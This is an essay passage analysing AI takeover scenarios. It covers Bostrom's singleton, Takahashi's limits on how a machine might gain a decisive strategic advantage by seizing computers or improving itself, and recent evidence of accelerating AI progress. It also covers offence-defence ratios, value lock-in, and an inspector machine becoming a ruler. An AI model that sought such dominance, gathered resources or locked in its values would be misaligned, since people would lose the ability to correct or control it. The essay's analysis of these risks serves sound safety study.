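A singleton can also allow a lot of variety. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, whose citizens pursue very different goals under one government. A ruling machine might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed, like Tegmark's gatekeeper.

Bostrom's case for the hypothesis is partly historical. Bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and countries have since formed alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues, it ends with one authority. Better surveillance and lie detection would make that authority easier to maintain. A disaster might win it public support, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. Or one agency might get so far ahead in AI that it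 could stop others from catching up.

The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Many states also grew by fighting or fearing their neighbours, which a world government would not have. Bostrom adds that cryptography could make central control harder, and that people who expect a singleton to do more harm than good may prevent one. The word "eventually" also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute.

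How hard people resist a singleton will depend on what they expect from it. It could end arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and independent powers might never manage to do either. But a bad singleton would have no outside competitors, whereas today, when a country ruins its economy, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and the rest can see that life is better elsewhere. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a range of different societies within its borders to reduce this danger.

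### Six limits on a runaway machine

An intelligence explosion matters most for the last of Bostrom's routes, in which one agency gets far ahead. That agency would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Koichi Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, the English version of a 2018 paper) uses a stricter definition, in which the leader must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Even the US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 doesn't look decisive by that standard, because the United States didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own weapons.

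Takahashi describes six limits that could keep a machine from getting that far. One is autonomy, since a machine that needs human instructions whenever something unexpected happens can't rule anybody. He saw no physical reason machines couldn't match the brain's autonomy, though he thought the cost was unknown. OpenAI's agents have since worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours without anyone supervising each step, so this limit now looks weak.

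Another factor is a mind's ability to redesign itself. This is much easier if its parts can be improved separately. With ten parts and ten possible designs for each, there are ten billion combinations to try. If the best design for each part doesn't depend on the others, a hundred tests are enough. When Takahashi wrote, nobody had shown that a mind of human level or above would have parts this independent.

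Energy is a third limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Computer switches in Takahashi's comparison used a few thousand times that much, so there is plenty of room for improvement, and the human brain runs on about 10 watts. But a conventional computer far beyond the human level would still need a great deal of energy. Better hardware could help, but inventing it takes time, because experiments on new materials take as long as the physical processes being studied, however fast the experimenter thinks, and detailed simulations are often slower than the real thing.

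Distance slows a large machine. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, but only 33 nanoseconds to cross a ten-metre room. A machine with parts all over the planet therefore can't think as a single unit about anything that happens very fast. It could station copies of itself around the world to react locally, but if the links between them failed, the copies would have to wait for each other or risk conflicting decisions.

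The sixth limit is that a machine has to outguess its rivals, which may take far more computing power than they have. Takahashi expects one of four outcomes, depending on which limits hold.

| Outcome | How it comes about |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence | Machines never learn to work without human instructions |
| Ecosystem | Machines work on their own, but the limits stop all of them short of a decisive advantage |
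| Several powers | A decisive advantage is possible, but treaties, politics or rivals keep anyone from gaining it |
| One ruler | A single machine gets past or around all six limits |

The ecosystem is closest to the multi-species model. Machines and people rely on one another so heavily that nobody can switch the system off, much as nobody could switch off the internet today. A world of several powers is less secure, because a shift in the balance of power or an act of terrorism could still produce a single ruler. Takahashi thinks the outcome may depend on whether designers can curb the machines' tendency to gather resources.

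A machine could become the ruler by taking over most of the world's computers, which Takahashi calls an outward intelligence explosion, but it would still have to deal with distance and rivals. In an inward explosion, it would keep improving its own hardware until a small initial advantage became enormous. This would require laboratories, factories and the time to use them.

### Why a small lead may not be enough

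Takahashi's argument about rivals starts from machines with similar amounts of energy and material. To dominate the others, one of them has to predict what they will do, and what will follow from it, before they can react. Many problems of this kind get exponentially harder as they get bigger. Suppose a rival has ten plausible options at every step. Looking one step ahead means checking 10 possibilities, two steps 100, and n steps 10ⁿ. A machine with F times as much computing power as its rival can therefore look further ahead by

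log₁₀ F steps

A thousand times the computing power buys three extra steps, and a million times buys six.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the most intelligent machine automatically wins, but it is less convincing as a guarantee that no machine will. A machine might find a shortcut that lets it skip checking most of the possibilities. Seeing one step further ahead may also be enough, since a chess player who always sees one move further than the opponent will win most of their games. Some advantages, such as a factory that makes twice as many drones, have little to do with prediction.

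Takahashi also allows for luck. A machine might get ahead by chance and use the time before the others catch up to make its lead permanent. He calls this a "frozen accident". How likely it is depends on how much a temporary lead is worth, and that depends on the speed of progress. If rivals are L months behind and ability doubles every T months, the leader's advantage is

2^(L/T)

A leader three months ahead of its rivals is twice as able as they are if ability doubles every three months, eight times as able if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as able if it doubles every week. An intelligence explosion would therefore make the leader more dominant even if its rivals copied its methods as quickly as before.

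The two formulas have opposing implications. If "ability" means computing power, an eightfold advantage adds less than one extra step of prediction in the example above, and an 8,000-fold advantage adds about four. The rivals also catch up three months after progress ends, unless the leader has used its advantage to stop them.

### Faster progress and narrow gaps

The speed of progress became easier to study in November 2026, when OpenAI published figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, compares the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early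 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post with the original figures, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki links these scores to what the models could do. GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99, could hold a conversation, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

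The seven-fold acceleration may not be the start of an intelligence explosion, because OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefits of the delayed research all at once. If so, the recent pace may not last. But OpenAI also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models, and Pachocki thinks a sudden rush of AI discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

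The evidence from Anthropic is also open to dispute. METR estimates that progress there doubled in speed, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist is less sure, noting in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering and coding agents weren't yet good enough to be the cause. Anthropic might have had the same jump later.

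Whether AI progress appears to have sped up also depends on the test. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. Progress was steady on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

If nostalgebraist's account is right, leads at the top have been short. OpenAI pulled ahead after its jump in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own in late 2025. For the one direct comparison between companies, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Suleyman's announcement that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, about 0.06 behind the OpenAI model that scored 0.76. OpenAI would have needed more than two and a half years to improve by that much at its pace before February, but would need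 only four and a half months at its pace since then. The same gap in ability can therefore amount to a much shorter lead in time when progress speeds up.

None of these figures show how close anyone is to a decisive advantage. Pretraining loss leaves out the later stages of training, and Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Companies also delay releasing their strongest models, so the gaps between public models may be misleading. Above all, nobody has worked out how much better a model would have to be before its owner could overpower a government. A company with the best model might still depend on chip factories and police it doesn't control.

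The companies could try to keep anyone from finding out. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Such an agreement would be one way to reach Takahashi's world of several powers. But as Kaplan notes, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit based only on loss and still pull ahead through reinforcement learning.

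### Whether attack is easier than defence

The size of a decisive lead also depends on weapons. Suppose every rival has a strength of 1 and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. In the race above, a three-month lead gives the leader a strength of 2 if ability doubles every three months and 8 if it doubles every month. A leader with a strength of 2 can't conquer anybody. A leader with a strength of 8 can defeat two rivals who stand together, which takes 6, but not three, which takes 9.

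If attack is so easy that an attacker needs only half the defender's strength, the leader, with a strength of 2, can defeat four allied rivals, each with a strength of 1. But any one of those rivals is also just strong enough to defeat the leader by striking first. Easy attack therefore makes a small lead both valuable and dangerous, and gives everyone a reason to hurry.

Nobody knows what these ratios will be after an intelligence explosion, and they may differ between hacking, drones and war in space. Easy defence tends to preserve whatever structure already exists. It lets small powers hold out against larger ones, but it would also help a single ruler keep control. It would help rebels only if they had somewhere of their own to defend.

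### Making an order permanent

An arrangement is locked in if it is very likely to last for an extremely long time. According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel considers values locked in if a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) holds them and they never change.

Jess Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI would make it technically possible for a regime to last millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Past regimes changed because rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, and people reinterpreted the founding documents. A machine doesn't have to die, and it could keep exact copies of the founders' minds to consult if anyone later disputed what a rule meant.

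Digital records are easy to protect from decay. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being corrupted each year, and once a year a machine compares the copies and restores the majority version. With three copies, the chance that most become corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 330,000. With nine, it is about 1 in 8 trillion. This assumes the copies fail independently, so they would have to be far apart and safe from any single attacker.

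The regime also has to survive, which faithful records alone don't ensure. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep its yearly risk of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million. Surveillance might make a revolt that unlikely. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control could be stable for ever. But the founders' training method might have given the machines slightly different values from the ones they intended. Every copy would then carry the same error, so comparing copies wouldn't reveal it. An alien civilisation could also overthrow the regime, or the ruler might decide to change.

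The argument for lock-in shows what may be possible more than what is likely. Holden Karnofsky relied on it in his essays on why this could be the most important century in history, but he lists it among the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Lock-in can happen by agreement, without conquest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution and give it the means to defend itself. They could use it to enforce a dictator's wishes forever, or to guarantee regular elections and a right to leave. The second use would leave many more choices open, though people born later would have had no say in either case.

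### How one structure turns into another

Unless somebody locks in its structure, a society can move between the two models or combine them. For example, a singleton that governs many kinds of minds combines the authority of a hierarchy with the population of a multi-species world.

An alliance can accidentally create a ruler by trying to enforce its own agreement. Say five machine populations, each with a strength of 1, agree to limit copying and create an inspector to enforce the limit. If attackers need a threefold advantage, an inspector with a strength of 3 can subdue one member that cheats, but not two that defend each other. This design is fairly safe as long as the members will help each other. If they distrust each other too much to do so, the inspector can defeat them one at a time, growing stronger each time, and become their ruler.

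Hierarchies can also break up into rivals. If a ruling machine sends a copy of itself to a star ten light-years away, it has to wait twenty years for an answer to any question. During that wait, a copy that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would live through 20,000 subjective years. It will probably learn things that change how it behaves, as Moravec imagined for the space divisions of failed companies. The ruler could forbid it to learn, but then it might be unable to cope with what it found. Expansion is a problem for lock-in too, because a ruler that stays on Earth is easier to keep unchanged but can't be sure that nobody else will settle the stars first.

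### When two species become one individual

Humans and machines might also stop being separate parties. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, compare this to the origin of complex cells. More than a billion years ago, two kinds of microbe joined, and every plant and animal descends from them. One partner became the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left and can't live on their own.

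Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition, in which units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger one. Eörs Szathmáry helped develop the theory in the 1990s, and in 2026 he, Müller and Steels warned about evolvable AI. Selection acts on machines directly in the ecosystem scenario they fear, whereas after a transition it would act on humans and machines together.

For that to happen, human–AI pairs would have to vary, reproduce and pass on the way they are organised, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* Rainey's earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), argues that inheritance would be simple to arrange, because parents could copy the algorithms on their devices to their children's. An assistant that had advised a couple for forty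 years would then advise their daughter. If families with better assistants raised more children, those assistants would spread too.

Mitochondria pass almost entirely from mother to child, which ties their success to hers. But a company updates millions of today's AI assistants at once, so an assistant's future depends much more on the company than on any family's children. If a machine can move to another household, or do without one, its interests are much less closely tied to the family's.

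The process would also be slow. Ten human generations take more than 250 years, and an intelligence explosion might be over in a few years. Cultures can change faster. In the blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Bownds (2025) interprets Rainey and Hochberg's article as suggesting that competition between cultures could turn into competition between combinations of culture and AI. A country can copy its neighbour's use of AI in schools or courts within a few years.

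According to a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, the parts lost some autonomy in many of the great transitions, but the result was more complex and stable organisation. That stability belongs to the whole and may do little for the parts. People might end up like mitochondria in a cell, essential and well supplied but unable to leave or do much else. Even if they were bound to a machine for life, they wouldn't necessarily share its mind and could still disagree with it. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI pair would need further organisation to become a single thinker.

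### While the outcome is still open

For now, the leading AI companies and the governments that can regulate them have the most power over which structure forms, because they can choose to race or agree to slow down. Most people can influence that choice only as voters, workers and customers. If someone gains a decisive advantage, everyone else loses that influence unless the winner shares it. If the winner also locks in the structure, that choice binds future generations too.

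Machines can't yet choose their own place in society, though those that help design their successors may already be shaping it. In a society organized like an ecosystem, humans and machines would each run many of their own affairs, but neither could direct society as a whole. If the two merged into something like a single individual, neither could decide much without the other.

Until its lead is decisive, a leader needs chips, electricity and skilled staff from people who could refuse to supply them. After that it can take what it needs, and once machines can do all the work, it may not need those people at all. The members of an ecosystem depend on one another, but unequally, because a machine may be able to replace its human partners long before they can replace it. Only in a full merger of humans and machines would neither side be able to replace the other.
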